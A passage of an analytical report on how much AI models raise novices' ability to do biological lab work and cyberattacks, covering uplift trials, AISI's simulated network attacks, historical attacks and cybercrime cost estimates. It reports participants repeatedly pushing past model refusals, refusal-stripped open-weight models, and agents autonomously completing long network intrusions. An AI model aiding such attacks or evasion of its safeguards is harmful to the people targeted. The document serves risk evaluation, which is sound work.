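Only nine people succeeded on the main measure, five in the control group and four in the AI group, so one more success in the AI group would have made the groups practically level. The AI group would have needed 13 successes for the difference to be significant by the trial's test. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, the difference would not have been significant.

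Hong and colleagues calculate how often a trial of this size would detect a real effect if the control group's true success rate were 6.6%. The trial would detect the effect 36% of the time if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate to about 12%, and 73% of the time if AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%. The result is good evidence against a very large uplift from these models, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless model from one that doubles a novice's odds of success.

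The trial was too small because the researchers had overestimated the baseline. They planned for 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. On one task, assembling DNA, they expected about 59% of the control group to succeed, but only 18% did. Outsiders were too optimistic as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The median forecast was 12% for the control group, and Hong and colleagues report a forecast of 27% for the AI group. Specialists can overestimate the success of students in a stocked laboratory by almost a factor of two, so their guesses about terrorists should be given wide margins of error.

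Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. For the core tasks, they estimated a ratio of 1.3 (range 0.69 to 2.35).

This estimate is more informative than the comparison of four people with five, but less reliable, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. It also averages over very different tasks. Since 78% of the control group could already measure liquids accurately, AI could multiply that success rate by at most 1.29. For the harder tasks, which left more room for improvement, the data are consistent with anything from AI moderately reducing success to greatly increasing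 it. Policymakers shouldn't use 1.4 as a general multiplier for the risk of a biological attack, because it describes single exercises with mid-2025 models and equipment that somebody else had already bought.

### The computer-based study

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger uplift in the same year, with similar models. Their study used eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer (*in silico*). Ten people answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on longer design and coding problems. Each typically did one problem, either with AI or without. The time limit was 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions, five hours for the coding problems and 13 hours for the longest exercise.

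Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", and the review by Chan and colleagues repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The effect is still large, and AI helped on seven of the eight sets of problems.

Most of the sets have answers from only ten people, so the results could depend a good deal on who they were. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in general ability, but a person may learn something on a question with AI that helps on a later question without it. A few participants also found questions from two of the public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers relied on participants not to look at the answers.

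Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On practical problems in virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. On working with human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. Experts did better on general laboratory techniques, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with AI.

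These comparisons favour the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The experts might well have scored higher with another hour. They also worked without AI, so the study didn't measure how much AI would have helped them. It does show that a novice with a chatbot can match a specialist's quick answers on a written test.

The exception among the eight sets was the longest exercise, a design problem in virology. Participants without AI scored 58% and those with AI scored 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of AI, since nobody had to find the paper. This explanation is uncertain because some model refusals and the accidental omission of part of the instructions also affected the exercise.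 If it is right, much of the uplift on such problems comes from finding the right source, and an attacker who already has that source would gain little from AI.

### Why the two studies differ

The most obvious explanation is that a chatbot can't do laboratory work, so the participant still has to carry out its advice. On a written test, the model can produce the whole answer, and a participant can score well by copying it. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the questions about laboratory techniques, the best model scored 49% by itself, almost twice as much as the novices who used AI. The computer-based study therefore partly measures how willing people are to trust a model that knows more than they do.

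A written question also helps the novice, because an expert has already decided what matters and phrased it in technical language. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues think the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results arises partly because novices struggle to ask good questions and spot wrong answers. They also found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. For some laboratory skills, watching someone do the work may be better than reading about it.

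Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory, where a confident error can waste days, than on a test, where it loses a mark. When participants in the computer-based study said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without.

But whether work is digital or physical doesn't fully explain where AI helps. In the laboratory trial, AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which takes careful handling and a trained eye. It did not help with assembling DNA, where choosing the right materials is largely a problem of information. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

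This failure may not last. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that included designing DNA fragments. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running a program written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA with the expected sequence. If an agent designs the experiment and a robot performs it, a large gain on computer-based tasks could carry over into the laboratory. An attacker would need such a robot, so access to equipment would become a more important part of the baseline.

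### Developers' trials and the studies of 2024

Many later trials followed the design of two studies from early 2024. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, teams playing attackers planned an attack with or without a language model. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit over the internet alone. Both tested information and plans, not laboratory work, and the models they used are long out of date.

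Developers still mostly test participants' plans. Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon is large and has a control group without AI, but others are much smaller. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. They also report that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025. McCaslin and colleagues say that such trials can provide valuable information, but that it is less useful to outsiders who can't examine the methods. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned an attack.

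One of the newest trials, in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3. Beam's developer, Reflection, scored the novices' written plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant's unusual score had a large effect on it. Reflection nevertheless concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

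The trial can't support that conclusion. If both models had tripled a novice's chances of success, the two groups would still have scored about the same. Reflection would have needed a group without AI to find out whether either model helps. The trial had too few participants to show even that the two models are equally helpful.

The table compares the baselines in the trials published in 2026.

| Trial | Participants | What the comparison group used | Time allowed | Task |
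|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with little laboratory experience | Internet without AI | 39 four-hour sessions | Harmless laboratory work |
| Zhang and colleagues, written questions | 10 people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences | Internet without AI | 1.5 to 6 hours per question | Questions on biology |
| Zhang and colleagues, longer problems | 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program | Internet without AI | 5 or 13 hours | Design and coding |
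| Gupta and colleagues | People with a little relevant education, who produced 527 usable sets of plans | A traditional search engine | One or two days | Written attack plans |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small number of novices | Kimi K3, another AI model | 5 hours | A written plan |

The trials in the first four rows use a baseline without modern AI, so they measure uplift over a search engine. Only Reflection's trial uses a post-AI baseline, which means it measures uplift over a capable chatbot. The trials also differ in almost everything else, so the table can't show how far the models have improved.

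None of these trials randomly assigned experts to work with or without AI, so they can't show whether novices or experts gain more. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, and they vary so much that two small groups may not be comparable. Researchers could instead ask each expert to do one task with AI and a similar task without it, with half the experts using AI first.

### Students and determined attackers

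A student in a trial has several advantages over a real attacker. In the laboratory trial, students had free access to an equipped laboratory and a list of available supplies, and didn't have to hide anything. They were probably also quicker learners than most people. The 127 who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. Those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so a group recruited from the whole population might have done worse.

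A determined attacker also has more time than the trial allowed. The trial lasted eight weeks and counted anyone who would have succeeded in the ninth as a failure. It took about 45 days for half of the control group to succeed at growing cells, which participants had to do before they could start producing the virus, so many had little time left for it. An attacker can also study at night, ask other people for help, hire someone, or switch to an easier method. The 6.6% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of what a motivated person could do in two years with the same laboratory.

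The difference between the groups might be smaller or larger for someone more persistent than the students in the trial. Such a person might eventually succeed without AI, in which case the model would mainly save time. But they might also learn to get much more out of the model than a student does in eight weeks. Heavy users of AI in the trial were not clearly more successful than light users, but this is only weak evidence against the second possibility, because people chose how much to use the models and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

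The successes are more informative about attackers than the averages are. Five people with minimal experience and no AI completed all three core tasks, so a lack of training does not stop everyone, at least when somebody else provides the laboratory. More than half of the control group used the internet to learn how to grow cells, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say that this challenges the assumption that the need for tacit knowledge would make the task difficult. They also call the success rate much higher than anticipated, though they had planned for 53% and observed 55%. The result weakens the claim that the need for such knowledge always stops novices, but it also means that AI can't be credited with removing a barrier that many people overcame without it.

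The opposite inference is much less safe, because a more persistent or more talented person might succeed even if no student in a trial did. Attackers are rare and self-selected, so the person who matters may resemble the best participant in a thousand, and a trial of 153 people will usually not include anyone like that. Trials also take months to plan, run and publish. Hong and colleagues published about half a year after their last session, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

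## Cyber trials and AI agents that do the work

In the biology trials, people had to carry out the chatbot's advice by hand. An attack on a computer network consists largely of typed commands, so an AI system can carry out the attack itself or advise a person on it. RAND gave people chatbots to consult in a trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then gave the same challenges to AI agents in a follow-up.

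### RAND's trial with chatbots

RAND ran the trial from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 people. Half could use AI, and the other half, in control groups, could not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of questions that led from the first step of the attack to the last.

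RAND compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The technical participants are an imprecise baseline, because someone who has worked in security needs much less help to succeed than a programmer who hasn't.

AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed a whole attack. In every tier, most estimates were statistically insignificant, and the harder chains showed a floor effect because almost nobody finished them with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

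A trial of this size can produce an 18-point gain by luck. Suppose RAND had four equal groups of 39, and 7 novices succeeded without AI and 14 with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The 13-point gap between the tiers is even less certain, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. RAND calls this "limited evidence" that novices gain more.

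AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without making them better at every later step. This fits with the low completion rates, because help at the start doesn't get an attacker past a bottleneck near the end. Early help could matter more outside a trial, where a beginner who has got started may keep going for months. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

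Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either. They could also be biased, because RAND assigned people to groups at random but the comparison includes only those who finished. If AI helps some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison understates how much AI speeds up any one person.

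Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards on, whereas Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off for their biology trial. An attacker using an open-weight model with its refusals removed would lose less time, so RAND's estimate may be too low for that attacker. Comparing participants who did and didn't meet refusals wouldn't show the size of any underestimate, because people who ask for more help, or for more dangerous help, also meet more refusals.

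### Whether novices or elite teams gain more

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, published results in March 2026 that seem to contradict RAND's hint about novices. The popular version is the title of a SecurityBrief US article, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The data come from NeuroGrid, a three-day competition the company ran in November 2025. The analysis covers 1,078 teams that each attempted at least one of 36 challenges, 120 with AI agents and 958 without.

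Speed was the only measure on which the elite teams gained the most. The table gives the advantage of AI teams over human-only teams in Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, with the company's speed percentages converted to ratios.

| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage in the share of challenges solved shrinks as the teams get better, the same trend RAND found. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Only the speed results show the opposite trend, and published accounts of them disagree. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster, based on median times across all teams that solved a challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average,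 and SecurityBrief US reports that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams.

The 3.2 figure is also higher than a simpler calculation would give. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged them, which can exaggerate the overall effect, as it did for the mixed group of novices earlier. Hack The Box also reports that AI teams solved 27% of challenges and human teams 16%, apparently counting only teams that solved at least one. If so, including the teams that solved nothing gives rates of about 20% and 7%, or a ratio of about 2.7.

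A more serious problem is that the company sorted teams by how well they did in the competition, so a beginner with an excellent agent would count as elite. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes entering an agent that finished fifth and found 38 of the 45 hidden "flags" that prove a solution. The entrant only started the agent, watched for it to stop, and encouraged it to try something else when it gave up. The top 5% of 120 teams is six teams, so fifth place among the AI entrants belongs in the elite tier. The entrant was clearly skilled at working with AI, but the ranking doesn't show how well they could hack without it. RAND's tiers describe the participants, so they come closer to what an analyst needs to know about a baseline attacker.

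Teams also chose whether to use AI, and results from a later Hack The Box competition suggest that strong teams are more likely to do so. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that agents appeared on 17 of the top 25 teams in 2026 and on 33 of the top 100. Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents put those teams near the top. If strong teams were also more likely to use AI at NeuroGrid, part of the AI teams' advantage came from the people on them.

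The company also has a commercial interest in the result. Its report urges security chiefs to train staff to direct AI agents, which is the kind of training the company sells. Finding a large benefit from AI and finding a continuing need for skilled people both support that advice. This interest is a reason to look closely at the company's choice of measures more than to doubt its records of who solved what.

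RAND's random assignment deals with self-selection, which adding more teams at NeuroGrid could not do, but RAND's trial was too small to rank the tiers. Both sources provide weak evidence that AI helps less skilled people more when the measure is whether they solve a challenge at all. They don't establish who gains more speed.

### The same challenges without the human

In April 2026, before the trial's results came out, RAND's researchers gave its challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs commands on a computer, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour; the human participants had been given eight hours. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in model fees. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful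 knowledge of cybersecurity, and they intervened only a little, to deal with frozen processes.

The two studies are compatible because only the challenges stayed the same. The trial used models from 2025 as chatbots, so a person had to ask the right question, understand the answer and carry it out. The follow-up used newer models as an agent, which could run a command, read the error message and try again without a person in between. The trial also compared people who had AI with people who didn't, while the follow-up recorded what an agent could do.

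Both the models and how they were used changed between the two studies, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. To separate the two effects, RAND would have had to run one of the 2025 models as an agent or give the 2026 models to people as chatbots.

The trial's control group can still serve as a rough baseline for the agent. Almost everyone without AI failed the harder challenges, and the agent solved them all, so the uplift for a novice with an agent must be large. A slightly different set of volunteers would hardly explain a gap this wide, though borrowing a control group from another study is usually risky. The exact size of the uplift is less clear because the agent's solving each challenge once doesn't show how often it would succeed.

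Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible but goes beyond the test, because researchers rather than novices ran the agent. A novice might not recognise a frozen process, or might stop too early. The researchers also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. They treat this as a warning about systems that defenders have only partly repaired. Time and cost figures from such a run are also too low for an untouched target.

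### Cost, speed, supervision and attempts

When an AI agent does the work itself, two operators with very different skills can get nearly the same result. On RAND's harder challenges, a novice with an agent goes from failing to succeeding, while an expert who could have succeeded without one saves some hours. The operator's skill therefore has little effect on how well the AI-assisted attacker does, but it affects the baseline as much as before.

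AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, covers tasks that AISI grades by skill level, from ones suited to a technical person with little security knowledge to ones that typically need more than ten years' experience. No model could complete a task at the top level before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, succeeded at 73% of tasks at that level. Anyone who can start such a model and pay for it can get that work done without having that experience.

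Analysts should therefore describe both attackers using the same quantities: how much human work each attempt takes, what the human has to know, what the attempt costs, how likely it is to succeed, and how many attempts the attacker can make. The table does this for invented attackers, assuming that labour costs $100 an hour and each attempt is against a different target.

| Quantity | Novice without AI | Expert without AI | Either of them using an agent |
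|---|---|---|---|
| Human work per attempt | 20 hours | 20 hours | 30 minutes |
| What the human must know | Too little to succeed | How to carry out the attack | How to install and restart the agent |
| Computing cost per attempt | None | None | $100 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Attempts in a 40-hour week | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Expected successes per week | 0 | 1.8 | 24 |
| Cost per success | No success at any price | $2,222 | $500 |

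The cost per success is the cost of an attempt, including labour, divided by the chance that it succeeds. For the agent, that is ($100 + $50) ÷ 0.3, or $500. Using the agent lowers the expert's chance of success per attempt from 90% to 30%, but the expert gets 13 times as many successes a week, each at less than a quarter of the cost. A trial that gave everybody one attempt would show neither gain.

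The agent's chance of success also depends on its budget of *tokens*, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research that varied this budget. GPT-5.3 Codex could do half of the tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and half of those that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Evaluators need to state the budget because it matters as much as the attacker's training used to.

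Running copies side by side also saves time. Anthropic entered its model Claude in hacking competitions in 2025 and ran several copies at once on different challenges. In one competition, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. Anthropic says adding agents is arguably easier than finding more human experts, which is surely right for an attacker with money but few contacts.

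Repeated attempts on the same target help less than independent attempts would, because copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses. If the model can't do a necessary step, every run will fail.

Defenders may also notice a failed attempt. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The agent's chance of ever getting in is then 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, no matter how many times it tries. The expert's chance is 95%. Skill still matters a great deal when the attacker wants one particular, well-watched target, but much less when any of a thousand targets would do.

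*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but probably won't change their goals. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC said the attackers behind the AI-assisted attacks reported since September 2026 had gained speed, persistence and low cost, but no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

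### The 32-step simulated attack

RAND's challenges are short. To test whether an agent can keep going through a long operation, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. As a baseline, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but it did not measure this.

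The table shows how often models completed this network and two others in 2026. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and "Zero Energy" is a better-protected company network.

| Simulated network | Model | Reported | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
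| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which used a newer version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the simulation.

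Ten runs are too few to give a precise success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. A small improvement at each step can also double the completion rate of a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time.

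The runs cost much less than 20 hours of an expert's time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, and at $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But an attacker using a cheaper model may pay for many runs without succeeding. On average, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

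The important number for a post-AI baseline is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI has only a few simulated networks, so it considers the evidence from them weaker than the evidence from its shorter tasks.

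The newest results are from Zero Energy, a network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI planted a way into its earlier networks but not into this one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to completing The Last Ones, never solved it.

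The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while the median run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The success rate hardly changed between the two versions because it was already at its ceiling, but the median cost fell by about 60%, which an evaluator who recorded only successes would have missed.

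In Zero Energy, however, AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. To estimate that uplift from these results, an analyst would need to know how often each kind of attacker gets into such a network without AI, and how long it takes them.

### What the missing defenders leave out

The Last Ones had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had network access.

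The absence of defenders also affects the human baseline. An expert who doesn't have to hide can work quickly, so the 20-hour estimate applies to an unguarded network. On a guarded network, the expert would slow down and the agent might too, and nobody can calculate the new ratio from the old one. An agent that succeeds by trying many things in quick succession may lose more from having to avoid detection than a patient human does.

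Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but still no people watching for intruders. AISI turned off the models' safeguards and one of the operating system's protections. It also gave the models more access at the start than it intended, though Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they still had no login details. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

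The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models, which might do better with a larger budget, better software around them or human guidance. But the result does not establish a minimum for success against real companies, because the missing defenders and the accidental head start both made the task easier.

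Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies by themselves.

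AISI and RAND want future tests to include active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. An evaluator would then have to specify a baseline defender as carefully as a baseline attacker, including whether the defender has AI. If both sides get better agents at the same time, a test that updates only the attacker's agents will overstate the change in risk.

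## What the record of real attackers says about the baseline

Trials and simulated networks show what volunteers and AI agents can do with a task researchers chose, but not how many people attempt a real attack each year, what those people are like, or how often they succeed. Analysts look for that information in past attacks, crime statistics and *threat intelligence*, which is what security companies, AI developers and governments learn by watching actual attackers.

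### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek describes the Japanese cult's programme as the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme uncovered so far. He counts it and the anthrax letters sent to American media and politicians in 2001 as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind.

Aum set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, after failing to gain influence in elections. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* reports that nobody noticed its first biological attacks that year because the agent was harmless, and that its release of a different agent in 1993 injured no one. The cult did more harm with chemical weapons. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) recounts that the cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed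 13 people and injured more than 5,500.

The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Officials said in the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* that a scientist, Bruce Ivins, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. A prosecutor said in PBS's *Government Details How Anthrax Investigation Led to Army Scientist* that Ivins controlled the source material and had worked unusually long hours alone in the laboratory where it was stored.

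| | Aum's biological weapons | Aum's chemical weapons | The 2001 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A cult with its own scientists | The same cult | One Army scientist, according to investigators |
| Main advantages | Money, staff and years to keep trying | The same | Professional skill, and access through his job |
| Outcome | No known injuries | 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured in Tokyo | 5 dead and 17 ill |
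| Main obstacle | Making an agent that worked | Overcome well enough to kill | Largely removed by his job |

Aum Shinrikyo is useful to analysts because it attempted both biological and chemical weapons within a few years. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton studied both programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig attributes their different results to the skills each required. Growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", he says, while a suitably trained chemist can "follow the recipe". This fits the view that tacit knowledge is the main barrier to making biological weapons. But with only one failed biological programme, analysts can't tell whether the cause was a lack of tacit knowledge, bad management or bad luck.

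A scale based on budget can also mislead. Aum was wealthy, but its biological attacks injured nobody, while the anthrax letters killed five people. If the investigators were right about Ivins, skill and access mattered more than money for this task.

Neither attacker was a novice, so these cases provide no success rate for the novices described in developers' lower biological thresholds. Both attackers worked without AI, since capable chatbots didn't exist in 1995 or 2001, but they also lacked many ordinary tools available today. The cases would therefore be out of date even as a pre-AI baseline.

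The profile of the letter writer also depends on investigators having identified the right person. The Black Vault's *Amerithrax Investigation* recounts that Ivins took his own life before prosecutors could file charges, so no court tested the case against him. If someone else sent the letters, a threat model based on Ivins's training and laboratory access describes the wrong attacker.

### What two cases leave open

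One harmful attack in two biological efforts gives a success rate of 50%. If we treat the two as a random sample of all such efforts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%, so two cases rule out almost no success rate. A broader definition of these efforts would bring in more cases, but the cases would have less in common.

It is also unclear what to count as an attempt. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum. An analyst who assumed the cult would make only one attempt, in 1990, would have predicted no casualties and missed the 1995 sarin attack.

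The biggest problem is that the record leaves out most people who gave up. Suppose 40 groups try to make a biological weapon. Two succeed, two fail publicly, and 36 give up unnoticed. The public record shows two successes in four attempts, or 50%, but the true rate is 5%. If an AI system then makes each group 1.5 times as likely to succeed, an analyst who trusts the public record would expect the success rate to rise by 25 percentage points, when it would actually rise by 2.5.

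Nobody noticed Aum's failed attacks in 1990, and they might have stayed hidden in this way if the cult had then lost interest. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* explains that much of what we know about the biological programme comes from interviews with key members, some on death row. We therefore know about the best-documented failure in the field largely because the same group succeeded with a different weapon.

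Secrecy can also bias the record in the other direction, making it understate how many capable attackers there are. Police may stop a capable group early and keep the details secret, and governments rarely publish what they know about other states' weapons programmes. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out, so an estimate drawn from past cases needs a very wide range.

### What cybercrime costs in a year

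Computer crime leaves far more data, but most of it concerns the victims, who seldom know how skilled their attacker was. In the GovAI report *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) tried to measure the annual damage so that others could judge how much AI adds to it. They compiled 27 estimates, 20 of which they had to calculate themselves from other people's data. The estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

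There are reasons to distrust the highest estimates of what cybercrime costs the world. RAND's three models of 2018 produced totals from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion, and the largest would be about 22% of the world's economic output. The models estimated what attackers could destroy, which is much more than they do destroy. One treated every asset as exposed to cyberattack, which RAND acknowledged would include a cornfield. Security companies may also exaggerate because large numbers attract publicity. Cybersecurity Ventures predicted a cost of $10.5 trillion for 2025 (Braue, 2025, *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*).

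Lukosiute and colleagues built their own estimate from three independent sources.

| Type of cost | Source | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses' losses and repairs | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 2025 | About $200 billion |
| Individuals' losses | Academic survey of about 10,000 American adults, 2020 | About $200 billion |
| Prevention | Market researchers' figures for cybersecurity spending | About $100 billion |
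| Total | | About $500 billion |

Their 90% interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation for businesses shows why the interval is so wide. In the survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those had suffered harm, and the worst incident had cost the affected businesses an average of £8,260. That comes to about $726 per business surveyed. Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to cover incidents other than the worst, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale up from Britain to the world. The result is about $176 billion, which rounds to $200 billion.

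The factor of 3 is a guess, as they say. If only the worst incident cost anything, the factor would be 1 and the total for businesses would be about $59 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on a typical affected business were as costly as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. They reasonably think the truth is closer to the lower figure, because a few bad incidents probably cause most of the damage.

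The figure for individuals has a similar weakness. The American survey covered only six types of crime, so the researchers had to divide its figure by the share of all cybercrime that these types represent. They used 30%, but the 2024 share in their own table is 14%. Using 14% would roughly double the result, to about $440 billion. That is still compatible with their wide interval, but the central figure of $500 billion is less reliable than it looks.

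The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations, harm to national security and the distress of victims. Lukosiute and colleagues say some of these harms may exceed the costs they counted. The report has not gone through formal peer review, but it shows its working clearly enough for readers to check.

If AI increased the damage by 20%, it would add about $100 billion a year, which would reach a threshold at which some companies would consider extra safeguards. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that nobody could detect such an increase in the total, because the interval around their estimate is nine times as wide as the increase itself.

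### Losses reported to the FBI

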